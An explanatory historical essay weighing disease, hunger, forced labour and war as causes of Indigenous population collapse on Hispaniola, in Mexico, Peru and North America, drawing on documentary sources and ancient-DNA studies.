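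Children were scarce, though the sources disagree about how scarce. Livi Bacci puts those under 14 at 10% of the Taíno in 1514. *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola* (Cook 2002) reports that officials entered only 1,592 of 25,303 people as children, or 6.3%. The two figures probably differ because Livi Bacci's is for an age group, while the registers sorted people partly by their capacity to work, so a working boy of twelve may have been listed among the servants. Both shares are far below the roughly one third that children under 14 make up in a pre-industrial population that is holding steady.

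But missing births cannot explain the whole decline. A population with no births shrinks at its death rate, which in a poor farming society is normally 3% or 4% a year. The Taíno population declined two to four times as fast. Even allowing for people who fled or joined Spanish households, deaths must have been far above normal, which is the best general reason to suspect that disease played a large part.

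### Did an epidemic strike in 1493?

Disease may have helped the Spaniards on Hispaniola, but it also killed them in large numbers. The second fleet's physician, Diego Álvarez Chanca, wrote that a third of the men fell ill within four or five days of arriving. According to the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, at least half of the Spaniards died in the first three years, along with too many Taíno to count. Of the 2,500 colonists who came with Ovando in 1502, more than 1,000 soon died. Hunger, bad water and dysentery probably killed many of the settlers, and Columbus's description of intermittent fevers suggests malaria.

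The Spanish medical historian Francisco Guerra argued in 1985 that swine influenza was the main cause of the Taíno's disappearance. The fleet had taken on eight sows in the Canary Islands, and in December 1493 a fever broke out at Isabela, the new settlement. Guerra thought that it then spread to the Taíno. Cook shows that the evidence is thin. The descriptions of high fever and exhaustion fit many illnesses, and they do not mention catarrh, which Spaniards of the time associated with influenza. Influenza could have spread from Isabela along valleys and canoe routes, across the island and beyond it, but the existence of these routes does not show that it did.

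Guerra later suggested that typhus was also present, because Columbus collapsed in September 1494 with a sickness called *modorra*, marked by drowsiness and loss of the senses. Cook allows that the fleet may have carried typhus, since some of the men had fought at Granada, where the disease had recently appeared. But no witness mentioned the spots typical of typhus. Body lice spread the disease, and the Taíno were poor hosts for lice because they bathed often, wore little and cropped their hair.

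Smallpox is a more serious candidate. In the 1980s a bookseller in Tarragona turned out to have copies of several previously unknown letters by Columbus. In one, Columbus describes putting ashore a Taíno he had taken to Spain the year before, who had not died "as the others from smallpox on the departure from Cádiz". Chanca wrote that of the seven Taíno interpreters who boarded the fleet, five died on the way and two barely survived. Lovell accepts that smallpox reached Hispaniola with this fleet and blames it for the collapse.

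The letter is good evidence of smallpox in Cádiz, but the voyage to Hispaniola took two months. In a simulation that Cook draws on, people with smallpox become infectious about 12 days after catching it and stay infectious for about 14. Someone already ill at departure could pass it on until about day 14, the next patient until about day 40, and a third until about day 66. For smallpox to reach Hispaniola, at least two more people had to catch it on board, one after the other. The interpreters might have been those people, but not if they all fell ill in the same week, as Cook admits they may have. Most adult Spaniards were immune, and Cook roughly estimates that the whole fleet carried 45 susceptible youths, fewer than three per ship. Livi Bacci thinks smallpox was very unlikely to survive such a crossing, though it could have, and Cook presents this only as a possibility.

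Cook also concedes that no known document mentions smallpox among the Taíno on the island in 1493 or 1494. Livi Bacci says that the surviving records mention no deadly epidemic there before 1518, although friars, officials and colonists wrote a great deal about the Taíno's weakness and deaths. Cook replies that the early settlers were too ill to take much notice of sick Taíno, and that Spaniards seldom recorded common childhood diseases.

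For the first three years this is a reasonable answer. Las Casas wrote of great sickness among the Taíno between 1494 and 1496, and believed that two-thirds of them died in those years, but he thought that war and hunger had caused the sickness. Columbus also blamed hunger, reporting that the Taíno had destroyed their own crops to drive the Spaniards out and that the rains failed when they replanted. Cook suspects that Columbus misunderstood the routine burning of fields, and that many Taíno went hungry because they were too ill to farm.

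Cook's answer is much weaker for the years after 1502. By then the colony depended on Taíno labour, so its rulers had good reason to notice an epidemic. When smallpox arrived in December 1518, the friars reported it to the king within weeks. In 1517, an official inquiry had asked many witnesses, some of whom had been on the island since 1493, how to preserve the remaining Taíno. One witness, the colonial official Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, asked for surgeons to be sent to the mining towns because wounds were the Taíno's most common complaint. That would be an odd priority if repeated epidemics had been sweeping the island.

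Yet Ayllón also gave the best evidence that overwork did not cause all the deaths. He testified that villages without mines were losing as many people as those with them. He also said that most of the Taíno women who had married Spaniards had died, although they ate well, slept in beds and did no heavy work. Many of the survivors had consumption. Ayllón wanted the Crown to make encomiendas permanent, so he had a motive to clear the mines of blame. But his claim about the wives is plausible, because women who lived with Spaniards would have been the most exposed to their infections. Tuberculosis or dysentery can kill people steadily for years without causing a memorable outbreak. Livi Bacci accepts that new diseases raised the death rate in this way before 1518.

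Even a severe epidemic in 1493 would leave most of the later decline unexplained. If smallpox had killed 40% of 250,000 Taíno that winter, the remaining 150,000 would still have had to shrink by about 6% a year to reach 60,000 in 1508, and then twice as fast until 1514. This later decline would have happened even though the epidemic's survivors were immune to smallpox.

Cook suggests that a smallpox outbreak in 1493 would explain why the next one came only in 1518, when enough susceptible people had grown up. The death toll of 1518 counts against this. If smallpox had swept the island in 1493, most Taíno over 25 would have been immune in 1518, and there were very few children by then. It is hard to see how the disease could have killed almost a third of the population within weeks, unless the first outbreak had reached only a small part of the island.

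### The ancient-DNA estimate

*A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a population far smaller than Livi Bacci's estimate. The team sequenced DNA from 174 ancient people, nearly all from the Caribbean islands, and analysed it with 89 earlier samples. A Harvard Medical School summary gives the result as 10,000 to 50,000 people on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together.

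The method relies on how often people are distant relatives. Two people who share a recent ancestor can inherit long identical stretches of DNA from that person. Each generation breaks the stretches into shorter pieces, so long ones indicate a recent ancestor. In a small population, two people picked at random are more likely to share a recent ancestor. The team compared the X chromosomes of men buried at different sites and found many long shared stretches, including some that linked 19 pairs of distant cousins on different islands.

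The amount of sharing gives an estimate of the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would show the same amount. For the two islands, the estimate was 3,082, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,530 to 8,150. Real populations are typically three times the effective size and at most about ten times, which implies roughly 9,000 to 31,000 people. Ten times the top of the confidence interval is about 81,500.

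The range of 10,000–50,000 people for both islands is very difficult to reconcile with the Spanish figures. Las Casas's figure of 60,000 for 1508 exceeds the top of that range, even though it covers only Hispaniola and comes after sixteen years of catastrophe. The registers of 1514 are an even bigger problem, because officials compiled them to distribute actual people. If Hispaniola had 30,000 inhabitants in 1492 and 26,000 in 1514, its population had hardly declined, which contradicts every witness.

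Timing may explain part of the conflict. The genetic estimate averages over roughly twenty generations before the sampled people lived, and many of those people lived centuries before Columbus. If the population grew quickly in its last few centuries, the method would miss much of that growth. The ratio of real to effective population size is also uncertain, but even at the top of the estimate's confidence interval, it would have to be about 30 to fit 250,000 people.

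The historian Kevin Jon Fernlund accepts the genetic result. In *The Myth of Millions*, he puts Hispaniola's population in 1492 at about 30,000, argues that small garden plots and scattered villages could not have supported hundreds of thousands, and blames disease for most of the collapse. He does not discuss the count of 1508. If the population started at 30,000, then judging by the registers of 1514, nearly all of the decline would have come after that year, and the smallpox of 1518 would have been much more important. But confiscation would also have done more harm to a population that small. Three thousand Spaniards eating 9,000 rations would have taken 30% of the food of 30,000 people, before anyone went to the mines.

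Estimates that millions of people lived on Hispaniola before the Spanish arrived now look untenable. A figure near 100,000 would fit the evidence best, since it is only slightly above the geneticists' upper estimate and at the low end of what Livi Bacci considers likely. From that starting point, the Taíno population would have fallen by about 3% a year up to 1508, which hunger, forced labour and fewer births could explain without a major epidemic. David Reich, the senior geneticist on the study, warned against using a lower population estimate to play down the destruction, which he called "one of the world's first genocides".

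### The survivors

By 1548 Oviedo believed that fewer than 500 people of the original stock remained on Hispaniola, counting only people of Taíno descent who still lived as a separate group. Many others had children with Spaniards, Africans or captives from elsewhere, and officials did not count these children as part of the native population. Some of the depopulation was therefore due to absorption into other groups rather than death.

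The Taíno still have descendants in the Caribbean. In 2001, the biologist Juan Carlos Martínez-Cruzado found substantial Native American ancestry in the maternal DNA of modern Puerto Ricans (Yong 2019, *What Ancient DNA Says About Puerto Rico's History*). Fernandes and colleagues estimate that Indigenous people contributed about 14% of the ancestry of present-day Puerto Ricans, 6% of that of Dominicans and 4% of that of Cubans. They also found that ancient islanders and a living Puerto Rican share a maternal lineage that later migration from the mainland cannot explain. They point out that ancestry is not the same as identity, but Caribbean communities that trace their heritage to the people of the islands before 1492 still exist, and the team discussed its results with some of their members before publishing.

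## Did smallpox decide the conquests of Mexico and Peru?

On Hispaniola, smallpox arrived a generation after the Spaniards took control. In Mexico it arrived in the middle of the war. In Peru an epidemic may have come several years before the conquerors, although historians disagree about what the disease was and exactly when it struck.

### Epidemic and campaign in Mexico

The dates below come from Lovell and from McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*.

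| Date | Campaign | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| April 1519 | Cortés lands at Veracruz | – |
| 8 November 1519 | Cortés enters Tenochtitlan as a guest | – |
| April–May 1520 | A second Spanish force, under Pánfilo de Narváez, lands near Veracruz | Breaks out at Cempoala, near the landing place |
| 30 June 1520 | The Aztecs drive Cortés out of Tenochtitlan | Still spreading slowly inland |
| September–October 1520 | Cortés recovers in the allied city of Tlaxcala | Reaches Tenochtitlan and lasts about 60 days |
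| Late November or early December 1520 | Cortés prepares a new attack | Kills the Aztec ruler, Cuitláhuac |
| January 1521 | Cortés returns to the Valley of Mexico | Many Aztec warriors are still weak |
| 13 August 1521 | Tenochtitlan surrenders | – |

The Aztecs defeated Cortés before smallpox reached their capital. He had more Spaniards with him than he had landed with, because he had beaten Narváez in May and taken over his soldiers, but the Aztecs still nearly destroyed his force on the night of 30 June. By the time he came back and won, the city had been through an epidemic. This comparison is the best simple argument that smallpox decided the war, but it cannot isolate the effect of the disease, because Cortés also came back with reinforcements, boats for fighting on the lake around the city, and tens of thousands of Indigenous troops.

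The governor of Cuba had sent Narváez to arrest Cortés, and Narváez's fleet brought the virus. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, the official who had testified about the Taíno in 1517, sailed with the fleet. He reported to the emperor in August 1520 that Indigenous auxiliaries from Cuba had infected first the island of Cozumel and then the mainland. Most Spanish chroniclers instead blamed an enslaved African who came with the fleet, whom one account names as Francisco Eguía.

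### Dead rulers and weakened soldiers

Cuitláhuac was the most important victim. He had succeeded his brother Moctezuma, led the forces that expelled the Spaniards, and then tried to unite the neighbouring kingdoms against them. He ruled for only eighty days. His small son also died of smallpox, according to a 1609 chronicle in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs and many of their neighbours. The epidemic killed rulers elsewhere in central Mexico too, including two lords in the Chalco district who had governed for 33 and 35 years.

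The timing of Cuitláhuac's death was particularly damaging to the Aztecs. A new Aztec ruler normally raided subject towns soon after taking office to make them acknowledge his authority. Cuitláhuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had about a month before Cortés returned, and McCaa argues that this left him no chance to do so. Cortés won over the subject towns one by one, often by diplomacy. In towns that had lost their rulers to smallpox, he chose the replacements. He told the emperor in 1522 that the local lords had asked him to, but he had a motive to say this because he had no authority to appoint anyone.

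A military history that McCaa quotes calls the victory "more political than military" and attributes it partly to the deaths of two Aztec kings. Only one of them died of smallpox. The other, Moctezuma, died in June 1520 during the fighting in Tenochtitlan.

The epidemic also weakened ordinary soldiers. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who fought under Cortés, recalled that the Spaniards entered the city of Texcoco unopposed in January 1521 partly because many warriors were still too ill to fight. Nahua elders who had lived through the siege told the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún that the disease had greatly weakened the Aztec warriors. Another conquistador, Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, testified in the early 1540s that smallpox and measles had killed more than a quarter of the people and so hastened the end of the fighting. His testimony deserves some weight because he was asking the Crown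 to reward him for his part in the siege, and so had good reason to make the enemy sound strong.

Toribio de Motolinía, a Franciscan who reached Mexico in 1524, wrote that smallpox mainly killed the poor and children, while the siege killed the lords and leaders. If he was right, the epidemic did less damage to the Aztec command than the list of dead rulers suggests. Chroniclers recorded the deaths of rulers but not farmers, so such a list would look impressive even if rulers died no more often than anyone else.

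Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well. It passed through Tlaxcala on its way to Tenochtitlan and killed Maxixcatzin, the first highland ruler to support Cortés. Maxixcatzin had taken in the Spaniards after the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan, and had persuaded the Tlaxcalans to stay loyal when the Aztecs offered them an alliance. If he had fallen ill a few months earlier, Cortés might have lost the war. Tlaxcala was on the winning side, but its population later collapsed as its enemies' populations did.

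### Was there a catastrophe in 1520?

In 1993 the historian Francis Brooks denied that the first epidemic had been a disaster. He called it "a mild attack of smallpox" like those in Europe at the time, with some deaths and little further effect. Brooks compared five of the main sources and concluded that the stories of mass death went back to Motolinía, who had shaped his account to match the ten plagues of Egypt. In his view, later writers had copied Motolinía, so their accounts did not corroborate his. Brooks also thought the story of the infected African was invented, since Spaniards had no theory of contagion and would not have looked for a source. He maintained that the sources gave no cause for Cuitláhuac's death, which he dated to August or September.

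If Brooks were right about the best-documented virgin-soil epidemic, the case for all the others would look much weaker. McCaa was at first somewhat sympathetic to this argument, but he changed his mind after rereading Brooks's sources, along with every other published Spanish and Nahuatl text he could find that seemed relevant.

Several accounts of the epidemic are older than Motolinía's. Ayllón wrote within months of the outbreak, and Cortés mentioned it in his letter of 1522. Peter Martyr, a chronicler in Spain who died in 1526, recorded that the new Aztec king had died of smallpox. A Nahuatl chronicle, the *Annals of Tenochtitlan*, gives the same cause and places the death in a month that fell in late November or early December, when the disease was in the city. The Spaniards could notice that a disease passed from person to person without a theory of contagion. They used the verb *pegar*,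 to stick, for infections, as they did for fire and bad habits, and a Spanish medical manual finished by 1431 warned healthy people to keep away from smallpox patients.

McCaa also found that Brooks had relied on a corrupt text. The *Historia* attributed to Motolinía is a careless abridgement, probably made in Spain by someone who knew no Nahuatl. It puts the deaths at more than half the people in most provinces. The *Memoriales*, an earlier and better version of Motolinía's work, puts them at half in some provinces and a little less in others. It also contains a passage, missing from the *Historia*, in which Motolinía explains how Mexico's plagues differed from Egypt's, which counts against the theory that he was forcing events into a biblical pattern.

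The Nahuatl annals are perhaps the strongest evidence, because their writers recorded only the most important events of each year. The annals of Cuauhtitlan, a town north of the capital, list only two epidemics in the century before the Spaniards came, and both lasted several years. The same annals also list the smallpox of 1520, although smallpox usually left a town within a couple of months. The annals of Tecamachalco, farther east, give "very frightful great smallpox" as the event of 1520 and do not mention the war.

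In Spain, smallpox was an ordinary childhood illness. A chronicle of Seville reports that many children died of it in 1420, but that the year was good for bread and wine. In Mexico, where adults could catch it too, McCaa estimates that it would have killed at least three times as large a share of the population as in Spain. Motolinía wrote that everyone fell ill at once and there was nobody to make bread, and the elders who spoke to Sahagún remembered many people starving.

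McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99 to show how much nursing might matter. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died, or 6%. In a settlement about half that size that refused it, 163 died, or 74%. This was not a controlled experiment, and the settlements may have differed in other ways, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless care made a large difference.

McCaa concludes that the epidemic killed between a tenth and a half of the population, perhaps near the midpoint of 30%, though he admits that nobody can measure the toll. If smallpox infected 80% of the people in central Mexico, it would have had to kill 37.5% of its patients to reach a toll of 30%, and that rate is above WHO's upper figure for the disease. Hunger and lack of care could explain the higher rate, but Livi Bacci's doubt that smallpox ever reached every village in a large territory also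 applies here. A regional toll of about 20% seems at least as likely, with much heavier losses in some towns.

Archaeologists have found very little physical evidence to check the texts against. Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026) reports that nobody has identified a mass burial from colonial-era smallpox anywhere in the Americas. That is surprising if millions died, although the survivors may have been too few or too ill to bury people in ways that archaeologists would recognise. McCaa's case against Brooks is still convincing, because so many independent witnesses described an epidemic far worse than smallpox outbreaks in Spain.

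### Most of the deaths came after the conquest

The well-known population decline of 90% or more in central Mexico took place over several generations. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah, whose estimates are among the highest, calculated the series below, which Lovell reproduces. The last column is derived from their figures.

| Year | Indigenous population of central Mexico | Fall since 1518 |
|---|---|---|
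| 1518 | 25.2 million | – |
| 1532 | 16.8 million | 33% |
| 1548 | 6.3 million | 75% |
| 1568 | 2.7 million | 89% |
| 1580 | 1.9 million | 92% |
| 1595 | 1.4 million | 94% |
| 1605 | 1.1 million | 96% |

Even on these figures, two-thirds of the population remained in 1532, eleven years after Tenochtitlan fell. The lost third includes deaths from the war, the siege, a measles epidemic in 1531 and a decade of Spanish rule, as well as smallpox. The decline did not reach 90% until about 1570. Critics consider the starting total far too high, but McCaa finds that almost all the experts agree the population fell by more than half over the century, and probably by more than three-quarters. But in 1521, Cortés was fighting people who had lost perhaps a fifth or a third of their population.

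The two worst later epidemics began in 1545 and 1576. The Nahua called them *cocoliztli*, a general word for pestilence, and Spanish and Nahua writers described a disease different from smallpox. Sahagún claimed to have buried 10,000 people in 1545 in Tlatelolco, the twin city of Tenochtitlan, before he fell ill. In November 1576 he feared that three or four more months of the new outbreak would leave no Indigenous people alive. McCaa thinks both epidemics probably had higher death rates than the smallpox of 1520. Sixteenth-century writers disagreed about which epidemic was worst, and Diego Muñoz Camargo, the historian of Tlaxcala, chose 1520 because there were more people then who could die.

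Ancient DNA partly explains what cocoliztli was. In 2018, Åshild Vågene and colleagues published a study of teeth from people buried at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, a town in Oaxaca with a cemetery from the 1545 epidemic. They found *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes a severe fever similar to typhoid, in ten of the 24 people they tested from that cemetery, but in none of five people buried at the site before the Spaniards came. This makes *Salmonella* a strong candidate for at least part of the epidemic. The study can't rule out other causes, because its method could not detect RNA viruses and the samples came from one town. The result also doesn't necessarily apply to the 1576 epidemic.

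Cocoliztli, a disease whose identity is uncertain, first struck 24 years after Tenochtitlan surrendered. It therefore had no part in the conquest, though it may have made Spanish rule easier to maintain.

### What killed Huayna Capac?

In the usual account of Peru, smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac near Quito. His chosen heir, Ninan Cuyuchi, died soon afterwards, and two other sons, Huascar and Atahuallpa, fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* presents this story as settled fact, and in 1993 Newson listed the epidemic among the well-documented cases of disease spreading ahead of the invaders.

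Disease could certainly spread ahead of an invading army. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala recorded an epidemic that began in 1519, four or five years before the Spaniards invaded their country. It killed a king's son, and half the people fled to the fields. Their written account mentions coughing, nosebleeds and illness of the bladder, but even this is not enough for a firm diagnosis. According to Lovell, most historians favour smallpox, while those with medical training tend to favour measles.

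The evidence for Peru is poorer. The Incas kept records on knotted cords called quipus and had no writing that could preserve an eyewitness description as Nahuatl annals did. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the documentary evidence for any smallpox epidemic there before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". Almost all of it is short passages in chronicles, few of which state clearly that Huayna Capac died of smallpox. McCaa had defended accounts of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico against Brooks, so he was hardly inclined to doubt such epidemics on principle.

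The earliest testimony dates from a Spanish inquiry of 1540–41, more than a decade after the emperor's death. According to it, he died of smallpox the year after he heard that Christians had entered his lands. Pedro Cieza de León, one of the better-informed chroniclers, wrote of a smallpox epidemic that killed more than 200,000 people. Other writers mentioned fevers, measles, or *bubas*, a word that meant sores and that Spaniards often used for syphilis. By the 1540s the Spaniards knew what smallpox had done in Mexico, and they may have assumed that any deadly disease with a rash was smallpox.

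In research for the InterAmerican Institute, James Kiracofe and John Marr propose bartonellosis instead of smallpox. Bartonellosis is a bacterial infection native to the Andes and spread by sand flies. It causes fever and a severe skin rash, and it was new to the Spaniards. Kiracofe and Marr point out that more recent epidemics have broken out among labourers on public works and soldiers on the march, and the Incas moved both in their tens of thousands. Huayna Capac was on campaign when he fell ill. The theory fits the setting well, but Kiracofe and Marr have to explain why most of the chroniclers whom earlier scholars considered reliable named smallpox.

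A rash is poor evidence of smallpox. Zimmer (2026) reports that geneticists found hepatitis B in the body of a child who died in Italy nearly 500 years ago. Specialists had long regarded the child as Italy's oldest physical case of smallpox, but hepatitis B can cause similar marks on the face.

The date of the emperor's death is uncertain too. Lovell places the epidemic in the Ecuadorian Andes by 1524, CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* dates Huayna Capac's death to 1527, and PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* dates it to spring 1528. All three dates precede Pizarro's invasion of 1531–33, but the disagreement makes the disease's route harder to trace. If the virus killed the emperor in 1524, it had only four years to spread from Mexico, whereas if it killed him in 1528, it could have come from early Spanish voyages along the coast.

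### Smallpox DNA from northern Chile

In July 2026, *Science* published *The genomic identity of early smallpox in South America*, in which Bruno Romero González and colleagues report the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas. Constanza de la Fuente Castro, an anthropologist at the University of Chile, had collected DNA to study the ancestry of people buried at Camarones 9, an Inca and early colonial cemetery in a desert valley. Romero González suggested searching the same samples for traces of disease.

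The team screened bones from 13 people and found smallpox DNA in the thigh bones of two, a woman of 30 to 35 and a man of 18 to 20. Scott, in *Ancient Smallpox DNA Hidden in Two Chilean Mummies*, reports that the two viral genomes were more than 99.9% identical, so both people probably caught the virus in the same outbreak or from the same circulating strain. Neither had detectable European ancestry. The virus belonged to an extinct lineage that split from a European branch in about 1296, and its place on the family tree is between Viking Age strains and those of later centuries. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) calls this the first direct genetic evidence that Old World smallpox was present in Indigenous communities during the colonial period.

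The genomes cannot show that smallpox came before Pizarro. The two people lived sometime between 1492 and 1631, and roughly a hundred of those 139 years fall after the conquest of Peru. The midpoint, about 1561, is also the year of the first outbreak in northern Chile that historians widely accept as smallpox. Camarones is more than 2,000 kilometres south of Quito, so we would learn little about Huayna Capac even from a firmly dated infection there. The DNA does not show whether smallpox killed either person. And because the remains were poorly preserved, the 11 people who tested negative may still have had it.

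The discovery does weaken one argument against an early epidemic. De la Fuente Castro told Scientific American, in *Chilean mummies reveal a lost lineage of smallpox*, that there was no historical record of smallpox at the site. If the disease could pass through a valley unrecorded, the lack of good documents for Peru in the 1520s is only weak evidence that smallpox was absent there. Other physical evidence from the period is scarce. CIDRAP knows of only one earlier publication on smallpox in sixteenth-century South America, a 2024 study of two toddlers in Peru whose bones have damage typical of the disease.

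The genomes also bear on Brooks's claim that the epidemic in Mexico was mild. Smallpox lost the use of one or two genes per century as it adapted to humans, and the Chilean virus was still partway through this process. According to Zimmer, some geneticists think that the losses made the virus deadlier and that it may not have reached its modern severity until the 1700s. The strain that came to Mexico in 1520 may therefore have been less dangerous than the one WHO describes. Shigeki Nakagome, a geneticist on the team, expects that it would still have done great harm to people who had never been exposed to it. But if the virus was milder, thirst, hunger and the lack of anyone to nurse the sick must have caused more of the deaths in 1520.

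### The four tests

In Mexico, the timing fits the view that smallpox could have decided the conquest, since it reached Tenochtitlan after Cortés's defeat and before his victory. But the epidemic there had ended by December 1520, and the siege did not begin until late May 1521. The defenders, most of whom had either survived smallpox or escaped it, held out for almost three months.

Nobody planned the smallpox outbreak, and the conquistadors who wrote about it mostly thanked God for it. Cortés exploited it by choosing new rulers for stricken towns, and Pizarro later showed the same kind of opportunism.

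Smallpox was far more dangerous to the Aztecs than to the Spaniards, because most adult Spaniards were immune. The difference between the two armies was much smaller, because most of Cortés's soldiers were also Indigenous. Suppose 1,000 Spaniards and 50,000 allies faced 100,000 Aztec soldiers, and smallpox killed 30% of the Indigenous people on both sides. Cortés would have had 51 men for every 100 opponents before the epidemic, and a little over 51 after it. Without the allies, his 1,000 men would have had no chance against either the original 100,000 soldiers or the 70,000 who survived. Smallpox could help him only in ways this calculation leaves out. His Tlaxcalan allies caught it first and had longer to recover, the Aztecs lost their ruler at a bad moment, and Cortés could choose when to attack.

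Smallpox was probably an important force multiplier for Cortés in Mexico, and possibly a decisive one. Lovell thinks that Tenochtitlan fell primarily because of smallpox. The Spanish defeat of June 1520 supports this view, since it shows that the Aztecs could beat the Spaniards when healthy, and Cuitláhuac might have held more of the subject towns together had he lived. But Tlaxcala chose to stay with Cortés after that defeat. Many of the Aztecs' subjects resented paying them tribute and had their own reasons to change sides, and an island city without allies was always vulnerable to a blockade. There is good evidence, including Vázquez de Tapia's testimony, that smallpox made the victory quicker and easier, but not enough to show that the Aztecs would otherwise have won.

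In Peru, whether smallpox came early enough to help Pizarro depends on what killed Huayna Capac. If it was European smallpox, the disease did arrive in time, and the Spanish hadn't planned it. If it was bartonellosis, Pizarro was still lucky, but his luck had nothing to do with European germs or immunity.

In Peru, Atahuallpa commanded a large army that had just won a civil war and was not in the middle of an epidemic when Pizarro's men fought it. Disease could have helped the Spaniards only by causing that war, through the deaths of two men. Inca princes had fought over the succession before, so Huayna Capac's death from any cause might have led to war. The empire also contained many peoples whom the Incas had conquered by force, and some of them rebelled or joined the Spaniards.

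The case that Peru would have resisted successfully without smallpox is weaker than the case for Mexico. Pizarro's most important success came in November 1532, when he ambushed and captured the emperor Atahuallpa, who had agreed to meet him. In 1536, after the civil war had ended, Manco Inca besieged Cuzco with tens of thousands of soldiers. Fewer than 200 Spaniards, along with their Indigenous allies, held the city for months until the siege broke up.

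## How much of the decline came from disease, and how much from war, enslavement and hunger?

The war for Tenochtitlan lasted about two years, so historians can study how a single epidemic affected it. Europeans took more than three centuries to colonise North America, and in most places written records began long after the first infections could have arrived. Historians disagree about when the losses there began and what caused them. The timing matters because colonial rule cannot have caused deaths that came before it.

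### A continent emptied in advance?

Henry Dobyns, who proposed one of the highest population estimates for 1492, also took the strongest position on disease. Kroeber had estimated that only 900,000 people lived in North America at first contact. Dobyns objected that such figures described each people when Europeans first met it, and epidemics could already have reached it by then along trade routes. Jones reports that Dobyns put this unseen loss at over 95% and so estimated that North America had 18 million inhabitants in 1492, twenty times Kroeber's figure.

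If Dobyns was right, most Indigenous North Americans died without ever seeing a European, and the colonists' later behaviour hardly affected the death toll. In *Born to Die*, Noble David Cook made a similar argument about the whole hemisphere, claiming that people died equally under every type of colonial regime. The theory predicts a steep fall in population soon after 1520, even hundreds of miles from any colony, and similar losses everywhere.

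### The case against germs alone

Crosby's 1976 article, the one usually cited for the disease theory, does not support this version of it. Crosby also stressed hunger and social breakdown, and he concluded that scientists leaned towards environmental explanations for any special susceptibility. But he emphasised missing immunity when he defined virgin-soil epidemics, and Jones finds that later historians have cited the article for both sides.

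*Beyond Germs*, a 2015 collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, attacks the disease theory much more directly. UBC Press's 2016 summary calls the impact of disease "widely exaggerated" and argues that war, enslavement, land seizure and forced removal helped to start epidemics, made them deadlier and kept populations from recovering. The medical geographer Jody Decker reviewed the book for a British Columbian books site (Decker (2017), in *Beyond Germs*). Among the contributors, Clark Larsen describes Spanish Florida as a case of structural violence, meaning harm done by institutions, and Debra Martin argues that "creeping genocide" was a greater challenge than epidemics for Native peoples of the Southwest.

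Decker agrees that smaller-scale studies have largely discredited the highest population estimates, but finds the book somewhat insular and wishes its authors had included demographers, infectious-disease experts and Native scholars. The lack of demographers is a weakness because "widely exaggerated" is a claim about quantities, and Decker describes the collection as heavily qualitative. Such a book can show that other causes mattered in many places, but it can hardly measure how much.

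Edwards and Kelton (2020) argue in *Germs, Genocides, and America's Indigenous Peoples* that colonisers created many of the conditions in which Indigenous people caught diseases and died of them, and in which their populations failed to recover, so deaths from disease are no reason to deny that genocide took place. Jeffrey Ostler makes a similar argument about the United States in *Surviving Genocide* (2019). In the 1830s the government forced eastern nations to move west of the Mississippi. The army put people in holding camps, and many died there and on the march from hunger, exposure and diseases such as dysentery.

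Jones is more moderate than some of the writers who cite him. In the 2003 article he wrote that the many accounts of appalling epidemics from Quebec to Peru made it impossible to deny infectious disease a dominant role. But he disputes that a lack of immunity is enough to explain why the epidemics were so deadly.

### A small loss every year

A formula makes Newson's point about small yearly losses exact. If a population shrinks at a constant rate r, its size after t years is

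P = P₀ × exp(−rt)

where P₀ is the starting population. Jones uses this formula to show that a loss of 90% in a century requires a decline of only 2.3% a year. For a loss of 95%, the rate is 3.0%.

Suppose a village of 500 people normally has 18 births and 18 deaths a year. Then colonists take some of its land and send its young men away to work, so births fall to 12 and deaths rise to 24. The village now loses 2.4% of its people a year, starting with 12 in the first year. If the same rates continue, 44 people will be left after a century, a loss of 91%, although a visitor in any one year would have little reason to report a catastrophe.

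The same arithmetic weakens one of Diamond's examples, the lower Mississippi towns that disappeared in the century and a half after de Soto's visit. A steady loss of 2.3% a year would have removed 97% of their people in that time, so their disappearance doesn't show that disease destroyed them within a few years, though it may well have.

Disease can also contribute to a slow decline, as it may have done among the Taíno. Other declines were clearly fast. Researchers need dates to determine whether the decline in a given place was slow or fast.

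### When did the decline begin?

One of the best-dated cases is the Jemez Province of New Mexico, where Pueblo people lived in large stone-built villages. Liebmann and colleagues (2016), in *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States*, studied 18 of these villages. They mapped the rubble of collapsed buildings with airborne lasers and devised a formula to estimate from it how many people had lived there. They used tree rings to date when people left each site. Their population estimates for the sixteenth century therefore did not depend on Spanish records.

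Spaniards first reached the Southwest in 1539, but the team found no large decline for about eighty years. The population then fell from about 6,500 to fewer than 900 between 1620 and 1680, a loss of 87%, according to the Harvard Gazette (2016). Extensive surface fires in the forest became more frequent from about 1640, which the team attributes to the disappearance of the people.

The collapse began after Franciscan priests set up missions among the villages in the 1620s. The researchers blame the daily contact that followed, which they say brought epidemics, violence and famine (HeritageDaily (2016)). Their dates are good evidence against an early pandemic in this province, but they don't show how many people died from each of the three causes. A loss of 87% in sixty years averages 3.3% a year, but the population could have fallen steadily or in two or three disasters. A SlugBooks summary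 of *Conquest and Catastrophe*, a history of the Pueblo peoples, supports the disaster explanation, describing a major epidemic of 1636–40 as probably the most crucial factor. Some of the missing people may also have moved away.

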